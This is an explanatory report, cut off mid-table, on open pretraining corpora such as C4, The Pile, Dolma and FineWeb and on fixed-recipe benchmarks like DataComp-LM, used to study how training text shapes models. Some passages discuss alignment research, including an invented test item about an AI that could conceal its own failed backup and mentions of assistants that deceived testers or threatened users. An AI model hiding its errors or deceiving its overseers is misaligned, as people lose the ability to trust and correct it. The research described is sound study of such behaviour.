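# Open training corpora and fixed-recipe benchmarks as testbeds for what pretraining data does to language models

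## What is a fixed-recipe data experiment?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. Its input and output are tokens, short strings of characters that are usually common words or fragments of rarer ones. The GPT-NeoX tokeniser, which is often used in open research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. As the network processes a very large body of text, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts its weights to raise the probability it assigns to the token that comes next.

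Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text such as a poem or a court judgment but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference training and reinforcement learning, which reward some answers over others. Before post-training, some developers add midtraining, a short final stage of base-model training on a different and usually higher-quality mix of text.

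The training corpus is the body of text a language model is trained on. For most open projects it starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that archives the public web and publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl reported that its October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. Little of that is usable as it stands. Raw pages contain menus, error messages and spam, and many passages are repeated, so corpus builders extract the readable text, remove duplicates and filter the rest. In *DataComp-LM*, which introduced a benchmark for comparing training sets, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and ended with 3.8 trillion, about 1.6 per cent. Selecting different text would have produced a different model, and a fixed-recipe data experiment is a way to find out how different.

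### Five ways to change the text

A data intervention is a deliberate change to the training text. It can take five forms:

- Remove documents: Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a blocklist to take out pages about AI systems.
- Add documents: the same researchers mixed in machine-written articles and stories in which an AI system behaves well when the stakes are high.
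- Rewrite documents: *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) stretches a limited supply of text by training on paraphrases of it.
- Reweight sources: Li and colleagues tried a mix of 67 per cent web pages and 33 per cent Wikipedia, books, code and similar material in place of web pages alone.
- Reorder documents: a developer could keep every document but hold the mathematics back for the final tenth of the run.

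Each version of the training data is one arm of the experiment. In practice the forms overlap. If the number of training tokens is to stay constant, any text that is removed has to be replaced. The blocklist flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues filled the space with repeats of documents that had passed, so their filtered model was trained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens in a run of 500 billion. That arm differs from its control in having very little text about AI and in having some ordinary web text more than once. The first difference is probably the one that matters. Adding documents also meant reshuffling the rest, and Tice and colleagues name the new order as a possible cause of some of the changes in their models' test scores.

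### Why published models cannot settle the matter

When two published models trained on different corpora get different scores on a test, the corpora may not be the reason, because the models almost certainly differ in other ways that could also explain the gap. They may have different architectures (the number, width and internal design of the network's layers). They may have been trained with different amounts of compute, which researchers estimate as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training the same model on twice as much text takes twice the compute. Their learning-rate schedules may also differ. The learning rate is the size of the optimiser's steps, and a schedule typically raises it at the start of training and lowers it towards the end.

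A small set of results from Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, shows how much this can distort a comparison. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on C4, an older filtered crawl, and on FineWeb-Edu, a newer crawl of pages that a classifier rated as educational. They then scored these alongside models of the same size, trained on the same corpora, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and publishes open models. The figures are averages over eleven tests.

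| Recipe | C4 | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 0.506 | 0.541 |
| open-sci-ref, 300 billion tokens | 0.548 | 0.567 |

FineWeb-Edu is the better corpus in both rows. But someone who had only the open-sci-ref model for C4 (0.548) and only the Hugging Face model for FineWeb-Edu (0.541) would conclude that C4 is better, even though the C4 model was trained on less text. Changing the recipe moved the score by 0.042 on C4 and 0.026 on FineWeb-Edu, about as much as changing the corpus did, which moved it by 0.035 under one recipe and 0.019 under the other.

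### What a fixed recipe buys, and at what price

A fixed recipe is a training setup that keeps the architecture, optimiser settings and number of training tokens constant, so that only the data varies. Researchers train one model on each dataset and give all the models the same tests. Differences in their scores therefore can't be due to a better architecture or a longer run.

Chance can still produce a difference between arms, because each run starts from random weights and the seed that sets them affects the result. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight-seed experiments with models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, and substantial variation remained when the data order was identical and only the starting weights differed. A gap between two arms therefore means little unless it exceeds the gap between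 two runs of the same arm. Few groups can afford the repeated runs needed to measure this. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore run-to-run variation, and Tice and colleagues, whose runs each took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, could not repeat theirs across seeds.

Fixing the recipe also limits how far the result generalizes, because another recipe might have given a different one. Li and colleagues tested three corpora under five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small), and the corpora ranked in the same order on their main 22-task score every time. They also tried two other architectures, one similar to the original and one quite different, called Mamba. Corpora that did well under the original architecture also did well under the alternatives.

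So rankings appear to carry over reasonably well, but the size of an effect does not. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, at 7 billion parameters, the same quality filter raised accuracy on MMLU, a widely used four-option knowledge test, by 3.8 points at a low learning rate and by 12.8 points at a higher one. They read this as good news, since the gains from better data and better settings add up. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to know how much a given change in the text affects a model, because the measured effect more than tripled with a setting unrelated to the text.

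A fixed recipe may also suit some corpora better than others. Li and colleagues picked the learning rate for their largest models by trying several values on an early version of their own winning corpus. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the same series, follows a stricter procedure in the reverse experiment. It fixes the data, varies the architecture, and retunes the learning rate for every configuration, on the grounds that settings carried over from one method can put another at a disadvantage. A data benchmark could also retune the learning rate for every corpus, but this would require several runs per corpus instead of one, and the recipe would no longer be entirely fixed.

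Another limit is that the ranking of corpora can change with model size. Most of the corpora that Nezhurina and colleagues compared kept their order from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters. But MixtureVitae, which contains a good deal of code, mathematics and instruction-style text, ranked near the bottom at the smallest size and matched FineWeb-Edu at the largest. A researcher with only enough budget to test the smallest models would have rejected it.

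### The four parts of a testbed

An experiment of this kind needs four things, and groups that publish them save everyone else most of the work.

Researchers intervene on the corpus, so they need access to all of it. They cannot remove, count or rewrite documents that a developer keeps private. This rules out most well-known models, including those that anyone can download. Li and colleagues point out that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma release the weights but not the training sets.

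Sharing a recipe, meaning the training code and its settings, makes the arms of an experiment comparable. If several groups use the same recipe, their results are also comparable across papers.

The evaluation suite scores each trained model and limits what the experiment can detect. If a change in the training text affects a model only in ways that no test measures, the two arms will look identical.

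The released baseline is a model already trained on the unmodified corpus, ideally with intermediate checkpoints and a record of its data order. It serves as a control arm that researchers don't have to train from scratch. Tice and colleagues took theirs from an earlier project called Deep Ignorance, which saved them most of the compute for one run. A known data order allows a closer comparison. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the same documents in the same order, but inserted material for several experiments along the way. The new model's training loss followed the original's so closely that both curves showed the same small bumps at particular batches. Such a close match makes it much easier to trace a difference in behaviour to the inserted text.

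### Capability and disposition

The evaluation suites in these testbeds consist almost wholly of items like this invented one:

> A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?
> (A) 2 h 25 min (B) 2 h 35 min (C) 2 h 45 min

B is correct, and a model that can subtract times will find it. Such an item measures a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Now compare a second invented item:

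> You are an AI system in charge of a company's nightly backups. Last night's backup failed because of an error you made, and nobody has noticed. Do you
> (A) report the failure in the morning log, or
> (B) run the backup again and record the night as normal?

Any model that understands the question could do either. The item tests disposition, or what a model tends to do when it has several options, rather than what it can do. The person who wrote the item chose A as the correct answer because they valued an honest log over a clean one, not because of any fact about the world. A score on a thousand such items therefore depends on a thousand similar decisions.

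Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference into mathematics, using the word "propensity" for what is here a disposition. In the usual statistical model of a test, the probability of success on an item is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the ability of the test-taker, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they give each item a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂ and make the probability of success proportional to

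σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The product is high when θ is between the limits and falls on either side. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second factor approaches 1 and the product reduces to the ordinary ability formula.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with probability one half, and $500 with probability one in a hundred. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the first option and a reckless one takes the third, so both earn less on average than they would with the second, even if their arithmetic is correct. In tests on six model families, with prompts that pushed each model towards one extreme or the other, propensities estimated on one set of items predicted behaviour on held-out items. Propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. This is decent evidence that the two are separate quantities,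 but it comes from models that were deliberately pushed, where the differences are large.

A test of the second quantity should avoid also measuring the first. If a model cannot follow the backup question, its choice of A or B is noise, and a change in the training text that improves its reading could look like a change in its honesty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore deliberately wrote easy items. Tice and colleagues used two-option scenarios that require no advanced ability, and included multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their models would know the format.

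Base models are harder to test for dispositions because they have no settled character. They continue text, and the same model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a nurse's. A disposition item can measure how the model predicts a given character will act, for instance after the words "You are an AI assistant". Tice and colleagues call this the alignment prior, meaning the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona. They argue that post-training starts from this distribution and does not fully overwrite it, so pretraining text might affect the safety of the finished assistant.

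They ran their own test of the idea on the DataComp-LM corpus. Its makers had chosen its filters by training models and keeping the filters that raised scores on items like the train question, and they named safety only as a direction for later work. More generally, researchers built these corpora, recipes and baselines to get more right answers per unit of compute, and others now use them to find out what makes a model report the failed backup. High scores on items like the train question don't show whether the tools are any good for this newer purpose.

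## How were The Pile, Dolma and FineWeb built, and what text did each leave out?

Open pretraining corpora are built with broadly similar pipelines. These extract text, remove duplicates, guess each page's language with a small classifier, and use blocklists to drop pages by web address or by the words on them. Heuristic filters, simple rules about features like line length and punctuation, remove pages that don't look like prose. The order of the steps, the thresholds and the text left out differ from corpus to corpus.

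### C4 and its word list

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, comes only from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Raffel and colleagues, who built it, published their scripts, but running them cost thousands of dollars. So Dodge, Sap and colleagues put a copy online and audited it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

C4's pipeline kept pages that a language detector rated as English with at least 99 per cent probability. It cut lines that did not end in a punctuation mark, dropped very short pages and any page containing a curly bracket or the filler text "lorem ipsum", and removed repeated three-line passages. Curly brackets usually indicate code, so C4 has little of it. The filtering reduced about 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 156 billion.

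Another rule dropped every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues also released a version of C4 without this rule, and comparing the two versions shows that the rule removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. It removed long pages disproportionately, probably because they have more chances to contain a listed word. The removed pages averaged some 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

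Much of the excluded text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by topic and found that only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation, such as "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual", were more likely to get a page removed than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" and "gay", and judged 22 and 36 per cent respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to exclude, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

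The audit found a larger gap between dialects. Dodge and colleagues classified each document with a dialect model built from tweets. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of the documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. A model built from tweets may misclassify longer web pages, but its errors would have to be very large to produce this difference. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word blocklists at all.

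### The Pile

EleutherAI, an open research group, combined web pages with text from other sources. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources, 14 of them new as datasets for language modelling. Crawled pages make up 28 per cent of the text but only 18 per cent of the training text in one full pass, because the recipe repeats some of the other sources. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) cites sources including the Enron corpus of company emails, support chats about the Ubuntu operating system and a collection called Books3.

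*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) summarises how EleutherAI processed The Pile's web portion. The pipeline identified the language, stripped menus and other boilerplate, removed pages that a classifier found unlike WebText, then removed near-duplicates. WebText, the training set of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, consisted of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. None of these steps targets offensive words, but the classifier still reflects a judgement of taste, made by Reddit's voters in the 2010s rather than by the compilers of a word list.

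The Pile includes Books3, a collection of books that Shawn Presser announced on Twitter in 2020. Many of these books are still in copyright, which is The Pile's weak point. Later builders were more careful about copyright. For example, all the books in Dolma are in the public domain.

### Dolma

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI made Dolma to train its open OLMo models. *Dolma* (2024) describes three trillion tokens of English from web pages, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopedias. According to *OLMo* (2024), about 2.2 trillion of these tokens come from 3.7 billion Common Crawl pages.

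Dolma's web pipeline identifies each page's language with fastText, a small, fast text classifier that most later corpora also use. It applies heuristic rules from C4 and from MassiveText, an unreleased DeepMind corpus, and then filters for toxicity with both rules and classifiers. It also removes duplicate web addresses, documents and paragraphs. A toxicity classifier can in principle tell a medical page from a pornographic one, which a word list can't. But it also removes insults and threats, so anyone studying how hostile text affects a model would need to recover them from the raw crawl.

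The institute released Dolma under ODC-By, a licence that requires users to credit the source. It covers the collection as a database, not the individual pages. As with every web corpus here, the rights in those pages stay with whoever wrote them.

### FineWeb

FineWeb, from Hugging Face, is five times the size of Dolma and also carries the ODC-By licence. Penedo and colleagues built it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from 2013 to 2024, in these steps:

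1. They extracted the text from the raw HTML themselves, since Common Crawl's own text files contained too many menus.
2. They dropped adult sites with a blocklist of web addresses, kept pages that a classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and applied MassiveText's rules on quality and repetition. This left about 36 trillion tokens.
3. They removed near-duplicates within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion.
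4. They applied C4's heuristic rules, except the one that cuts lines without final punctuation, because it would have removed around 30 per cent of tokens.
5. They added three rules of their own. A page goes if 12 per cent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10 per cent of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67 per cent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. This left 15 trillion.
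6. For the public release they replaced email addresses and public IP addresses.

They trained more than 70 models with 1.71 billion parameters to choose among the options at each step, and kept the options that raised scores on a set of capability tests. The rules in step 5 are sensible ways to catch navigation bars and lists of keywords. They probably also catch poems, screenplays and chat logs, which have short lines and loose punctuation, and none of the tests would have shown the loss.

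Deduplication deserves a closer look, because it determines how often a model sees each text. FineWeb's software breaks a page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 hash values from them, in 14 groups of 8. If two pages share a proportion s of their sequences, they agree on any one value with probability s. The software treats them as duplicates if they agree on all eight values in at least one group, which happens with probability

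1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

The chance that two pages are flagged as duplicates is 5 per cent if they share half their sequences, 77 per cent if they share three quarters and almost 100 per cent if they share nine tenths. Deduplication therefore usually removes a reposted article with light edits but keeps a paraphrase.

Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all the snapshots together, from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90 per cent of the oldest snapshots, and models trained on the remaining text scored hardly better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated. They then trained one model on the text kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on the text removed from it, and the removed text produced the better model. Pages from 2013 that did not appear in later crawls were more likely to consist of adverts or badly formatted lists.

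This is why FineWeb removes duplicates only within a snapshot, so a page that stayed online for years can appear dozens of times. An experimenter who wants to delete a particular essay has to find every copy, and can't assume that a model trained on the whole corpus saw the essay only once. Shorter repeated passages also remain. At IBM, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025, *GneissWeb*) removed repeated runs of more than 50 tokens from FineWeb and added several quality filters, reducing its 15 trillion tokens to about 10 trillion.

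### Dolma 3

Dolma 3, the Allen Institute's current corpus, relies more on labelling. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 8 trillion tokens of deduplicated web text. One classifier assigned each page to one of 24 topics, such as "Politics" or "Adult Content", and another scored its quality. The institute then split each topic into 20 tiers by quality score, which made 480 subsets. It drew its final training mix from these subsets by filtering on quality and changing the weights of the topics.

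Labeling documents suits data interventions better than deleting them, because a researcher can halve one topic or take only the lowest tiers of another without building a new pipeline. But 24 topics divide the web coarsely. An essay on machine deception might well be labeled "Science and Technology" along with phone reviews, so anyone interested in text about AI still needs their own classifier.

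The table below adds DCLM-Pool, the raw material that Li and colleagues provide for DataComp-LM.

| Corpus | Size | Sources | Latest possible text | Treatment of offensive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 156 billion tokens | One crawl | April 2019 | Drops any page with a listed word |
| The Pile | 825 GiB | 22 sources, 28% web | 2020 | No word list for web pages |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Web, papers, code, books, social media | Before February 2024 | Toxicity rules and classifiers |
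| FineWeb | 15 trillion tokens | 96 crawls | 2024, later extended to mid-2025 | Drops adult sites by address |
| DCLM-Pool | 240 trillion tokens | All crawls from 2013 to 2022 | December 2022 | None |
| Dolma 3 (web pool) | 8 trillion tokens | Web | Before December 2025 | Labels adult content as a topic |

For Dolma and Dolma 3, the dates are those of the papers that describe them, and the crawls must be older.

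### How much harmful text is left?

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) compared raw web pages from Common Crawl with the filtered corpora C4 and FineWeb. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label a million pages from each source for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. A page counts as "toxic" if it promotes the harm, as a guide to buying drugs does, and "topical" if it only discusses it, as a policy paper on drug laws does.

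| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all areas | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, all areas | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb is almost as toxic as the unfiltered crawl. Mendu and colleagues write that both C4 and FineWeb remove pages by hateful and sexual keywords, but Penedo and colleagues mention only a blocklist of adult sites among FineWeb's steps, not a word list. The figures fit Penedo and colleagues' account, because sexual content fell by more than half and the other four areas did not fall.

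Filtering also tripled the share of topical pages, mostly because quality filters discard many shopping pages, so news, health and law make up more of what remains. A model therefore gets far more discussion of violence, fraud and suicide per token from FineWeb than it would from the raw web. If a crude keyword filter were applied on top, most of the text it removed would be that discussion.

These figures are estimates from GPT-4o, which makes labelling errors. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand, it found 79 per cent of the toxic pages, and 87 per cent of the pages it labelled toxic were toxic. For self-inflicted harm, only 59 per cent of its toxic labels were correct, and the test contained only 12 such pages. The 1.6 per cent for FineWeb could easily be half that. The hand-labelled set also had a much higher share of harmful pages than the web does, and false alarms make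 up a larger share of flagged pages when harmful pages are rare. The drop in sexual content from Common Crawl to C4 is too large for these errors to explain.

None of the audit's five areas covers text about AI. A researcher can use the audit to estimate how much pro-anorexia material FineWeb contains, but not how many stories about machines that deceive their makers.

A sample of a million pages would in any case be a poor guide to rare kinds of text. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed entire corpora so that users can search every document for a word or phrase. Their index covers 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual version of FineWeb, as filtered for the Swiss national language model. Phrase searches of the German part took under a tenth of a second on average.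 They also indexed the 95 snapshots of a looser version of FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, and searched three of them. There is no such index of the whole English FineWeb, though they indexed one of its snapshots as a test, in under nine hours.

Searching for a phrase finds the pages that contain it but doesn't show how they use it. Their search for "vaccines cause autism" returned a blog post claiming that Japanese data prove it, a parenting site explaining that the evidence is against it, and a page that asks the question and answers "No". A search for "AI will deceive" would presumably return a similar mix of warnings, fiction and rebuttals. The index is useful for counting matches and finding candidates for removal, but a person or a model still has to read them.

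### Pages the crawler never saw

Some text is missing because website owners blocked the crawler. They do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers they don't want, and Common Crawl complies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 9.5 per cent blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6 per cent blocked GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI.

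News sites block crawlers more often than other sites do, especially if they are rated high for factual reporting. Among 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that grades news sources, 55 per cent of those rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with under 4 per cent of those rated low. By political position, 58 per cent of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 20 per cent of left-leaning outlets and 4 per cent of right-leaning ones.

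Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for the effect in FineWeb. Using a separate scale, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared a site's links on Twitter, they found that the most partisan sites supplied 27.7 per cent of tokens in 2020 and 31.0 per cent in 2025. They don't claim that blocking caused this modest increase. Their discussion section gives much larger increases, of 54.6 per cent for left-wing and 43.5 per cent for right-wing sites, but these are hard to reconcile with the figures in their results, so the smaller increase is safer to use. They also tested whether FineWeb's educational quality had declined as sites withdrew, and found that it had risen slightly.

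Robots.txt files understate how much text website owners restrict. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite work by Longpre and colleagues on C4, where robots.txt restricted about 5 per cent of the text but the websites' terms of service restricted 45 per cent. Owners' objections can also change a corpus after publication. Common Crawl honours deletion requests and sometimes edits old crawls, and Li and colleagues designed DCLM-Pool so that they can apply these deletions to it. Two groups that download DCLM-Pool a year apart may therefore not get exactly the same text.

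### Crawl dates and text about AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. C4 and The Pile contain nothing about it, and DCLM-Pool can cover at most the first month after its release. A model trained on any of these corpora therefore gets almost no text about people using AI assistants, the Bing chatbot that threatened users in early 2023, or later experiments in which assistants deceived their testers.

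These corpora still contain plenty of text about AI, as Tice and colleagues showed for DataComp-LM with their blocklist. But the AI text from before 2023 consists of fiction about robots, forecasts, academic arguments and writing about narrow systems such as spam filters and chess programs. A base model trained on it and prompted to act as an assistant can draw on these depictions but on very few examples of real assistants. Its alignment prior may therefore differ from that of a model trained on a 2025 corpus, and a result about AI text in one model may not hold for the other.

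AI assistants wrote some of the text in newer crawls. Li and colleagues left out everything from 2023 onwards, partly for this reason and partly to keep later crawls as a hold-out. Older crawls also contain some machine-written text. Dodge and colleagues found that Google's patent site was the largest single source in C4, and that up to about a tenth of the patents there were machine translations. But assistants' answers, unlike patent translations, often express opinions about how an AI should behave, so a model trained on recent pages can pick up an assistant's manner directly. An experimenter can't easily separate this from the effect of training on text about assistants. Careful news outlets also began to refuse crawlers in the same years, so newer crawls probably have less of the best reporting on AI than the web does.

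FineWeb is the most useful of these corpora for studying the change because Hugging Face publishes it snapshot by snapshot and has kept adding to it, at least up to the June 2025 crawl. A researcher could use the same recipe to train one model on snapshots from before ChatGPT and another on later ones. Everything else that changed on the web in those years would confound the comparison, though removing the AI text from both sets would make it fairer. Sampling from the original FineWeb without selecting by date gives mostly pages from before ChatGPT, since at about one crawl a month, fewer than a fifth of its 96 snapshots can be later.

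A corpus's release date can mislead readers about how recent its text is. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models, released in late 2024, take their scientific papers, mathematics and encyclopedia text from Dolma 1.7 but their web pages from DCLM-Baseline, the filtered form of DCLM-Pool. Their web text therefore stops at the end of 2022.

### Which corpora researchers use in 2026

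*OLMo-Detect* is a current example of the use of open corpora. It is a benchmark for membership inference, the task of telling whether a given document was in a model's training data. The benchmark requires a model whose training documents are public. Tice and colleagues used the DataComp-LM corpus.

Dolma 3 is now used in scaling studies, which measure how a model's loss changes with its size and its data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* takes its fresh text from a published 150-billion-token sample of the Dolma 3 mix and trains models of 14 to 600 million parameters on it. Each larger training set keeps every document from the smaller ones and adds more, and another 5 million documents serve as the test set. The same sample could also be used for small experiments on safety-relevant text, if it contains a large enough share of such text to measure.

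Researchers still use C4 and FineWeb-Edu as reference points, for instance in the comparisons by Nezhurina and colleagues. The Pile is too small and too old for most new models, but it stays relevant because the Pythia family of open models, which have public checkpoints and data order, were trained on it.

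## How does DataComp-LM isolate the effect of data?

DataComp-LM (DCLM) is a fixed-recipe contest between training sets. Every entrant trains the same model with the same code, and each training set is scored by how well the resulting model does on tests. The idea comes from DataComp, an earlier benchmark for image data. According to *DataPrep-Bench* (2026), DataComp scores ways of filtering image-text pairs by the performance of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. Li and colleagues presented DCLM at NeurIPS in 2024, with 416 baseline experiments of their own.

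An entry goes through four steps:

1. The entrant chooses one of five scales, which sets the size of the model, the number of training tokens and the amount of raw text to select from.
2. The entrant builds a dataset, either by filtering that raw text or by mixing in text from elsewhere.
3. The entrant trains a model on the dataset with the published code and the settings for that scale.
4. The entrant runs 53 tests on the model and sends the file of results to the project's code repository.

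### Five scales and what they cost

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100 hours | Raw pool, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
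| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual unit of training compute. All the training columns follow from the number of parameters N and the multiplier at the end of the scale's name. Li and colleagues set the number of training tokens D with a rule of thumb from earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that about 20 tokens per parameter makes near-optimal use of a given amount of compute:

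D = 20 × N × multiplier

At 7B-1x this gives 20 × 6.9 billion × 1 = 138 billion tokens. The compute is 6ND = 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (1.38 × 10¹¹), or about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Li and colleagues estimate that this takes 3,700 hours on one H100, or about 430 trillion operations per second.

The smallest model runs at only half that speed, so GPU time grows more slowly than compute. From the smallest scale to the largest, compute rises nearly 600-fold and GPU time about 280-fold. One run at 7B-1x takes as much GPU time as 140 runs at 400M-1x. Ten repeats of a 400M-1x run with different seeds take 260 GPU hours, slightly more than a single run at 1B-1x. Repeating runs to measure chance variation is therefore practical almost only at the smallest scale.

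Developers usually train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues trained their best 7B model on 2.6 trillion tokens, or about 380 per parameter.

### The pool and the two tracks

The raw text comes from DCLM-Pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens in 200 billion documents. It covers every Common Crawl archive from 2013 to 2022 and takes up 340 or 370 terabytes compressed (Li and colleagues give both figures). Each document comes with its web address and crawl date, so researchers can select documents by site or year. The builders did nothing to remove personal information or sensitive content.

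Li and colleagues had to choose a program to extract text from the HTML, and this choice affected scores. They compared three versions of the same pages at the 1B-1x scale, using the same filtering rules for each. Models trained on Common Crawl's own text files scored 20.7 on the main test average, while those trained on text from two dedicated extractors, resiliparse and trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it runs about eight times faster than trafilatura. C4 and Dolma both used Common Crawl's text files, so part of their disadvantage in later comparisons may come from leftover menu text rather than from their builders' choice of pages.

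In the filtering track, entrants may use only the random sample of DCLM-Pool documents assigned to their scale. Each sample is about 57 times as large as the training run, so if a filter keeps less than 1 token in 57, the model has to train on some text more than once. Li and colleagues limited the pools because someone training the smallest model could otherwise keep less than 0.1 per cent of the largest pool, and a filter that strict could never produce a training set of a trillion tokens.

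Entrants in this track may extract the text again from the original archives and use other models to score or paraphrase documents, even models trained on outside data. They may not use a paraphrasing model to bring in outside data, for instance by having it replace web pages with text it has memorised.

The mixing track allows any freely available source. Entrants must document their sources, the weight of each, and the share of the collected text that the model trains on.

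Entrants in both tracks may not change the training or evaluation code, and may use test questions only for evaluation and for finding leaks. They should also release their dataset or working code that reproduces it. Entries without either may still appear on the leaderboard, but with a label.

DataComp-LM also requires every entrant to prepare the text with a script that shuffles all of it. Entrants can remove, add, rewrite and reweight documents, which are four of the five kinds of data intervention, but the shuffling rules out the fifth, reordering. Anyone who wants to test whether it matters when a model reads a certain kind of text can still use the code, but has to work outside the contest's rules.

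### Training and scoring

The models are standard transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The smallest has 24 layers and the 7B model has 32. Each processes 2,048 tokens at a time. To fill that window, the code packs documents end to end, so the model can use an unrelated earlier document when it predicts the next one. Li and colleagues tried blocking this and saw little effect on the scores.

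The learning rate climbs to a peak of 0.003 at the three smaller scales and 0.002 at 7B, then falls to 0.00003. At 400M-1x, the climb takes 2,000 of roughly 7,800 steps, about a quarter of the run.

For scoring, Li and colleagues rely mainly on Core, an average over 22 of the 53 tests. They chose these 22 because the scores vary little by chance even for small models. Each accuracy a is rescaled by the accuracy c that guessing would give:

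centred accuracy = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, which the tables show as 100. On a four-option test, chance accuracy c is 0.25, so a model that answers 62.5 per cent of questions correctly scores 50 in the tables.

Scores from different tables in the paper are not always comparable. Li and colleagues ran some comparisons with a much lower learning rate before they settled on the final settings. C4 scores 34.2 at 7B-1x in one of these early comparisons and 37.1 in a later one. The text is the same in both, so the 2.9-point gain presumably comes from the settings. Comparing scores across tables can therefore confuse the effect of settings with the effect of data, which the benchmark is designed to prevent.

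### Do small runs predict large ones?

The benchmark is useful to people with small budgets only if the corpora that score best at 400M parameters also score best at 7 billion. Li and colleagues compared the scores of ten curation methods at 7B-1x with their scores at smaller scales. The correlation with the 7B-1x scores was 0.838 for 400M-1x, 0.956 for 1B-1x and 0.982 for 3B-1x. The 3B figure is probably based on fewer than ten methods, since the paper reports 4,800 H100 hours at that scale, enough for six or seven runs.

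These correlations are Pearson's r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, though the paper calls them rank correlations. If one corpus scores far above the others, r can be high even if the others change order. The Core scores that Li and colleagues publish for six corpora suggest this happened. The six include RedPajama, an open imitation of the training mix for Meta's first Llama model, and RefinedWeb, a corpus of filtered web pages made for the Falcon models.

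| Corpus | 400M-1x | 1B-1x | 3B-1x | 7B-1x |
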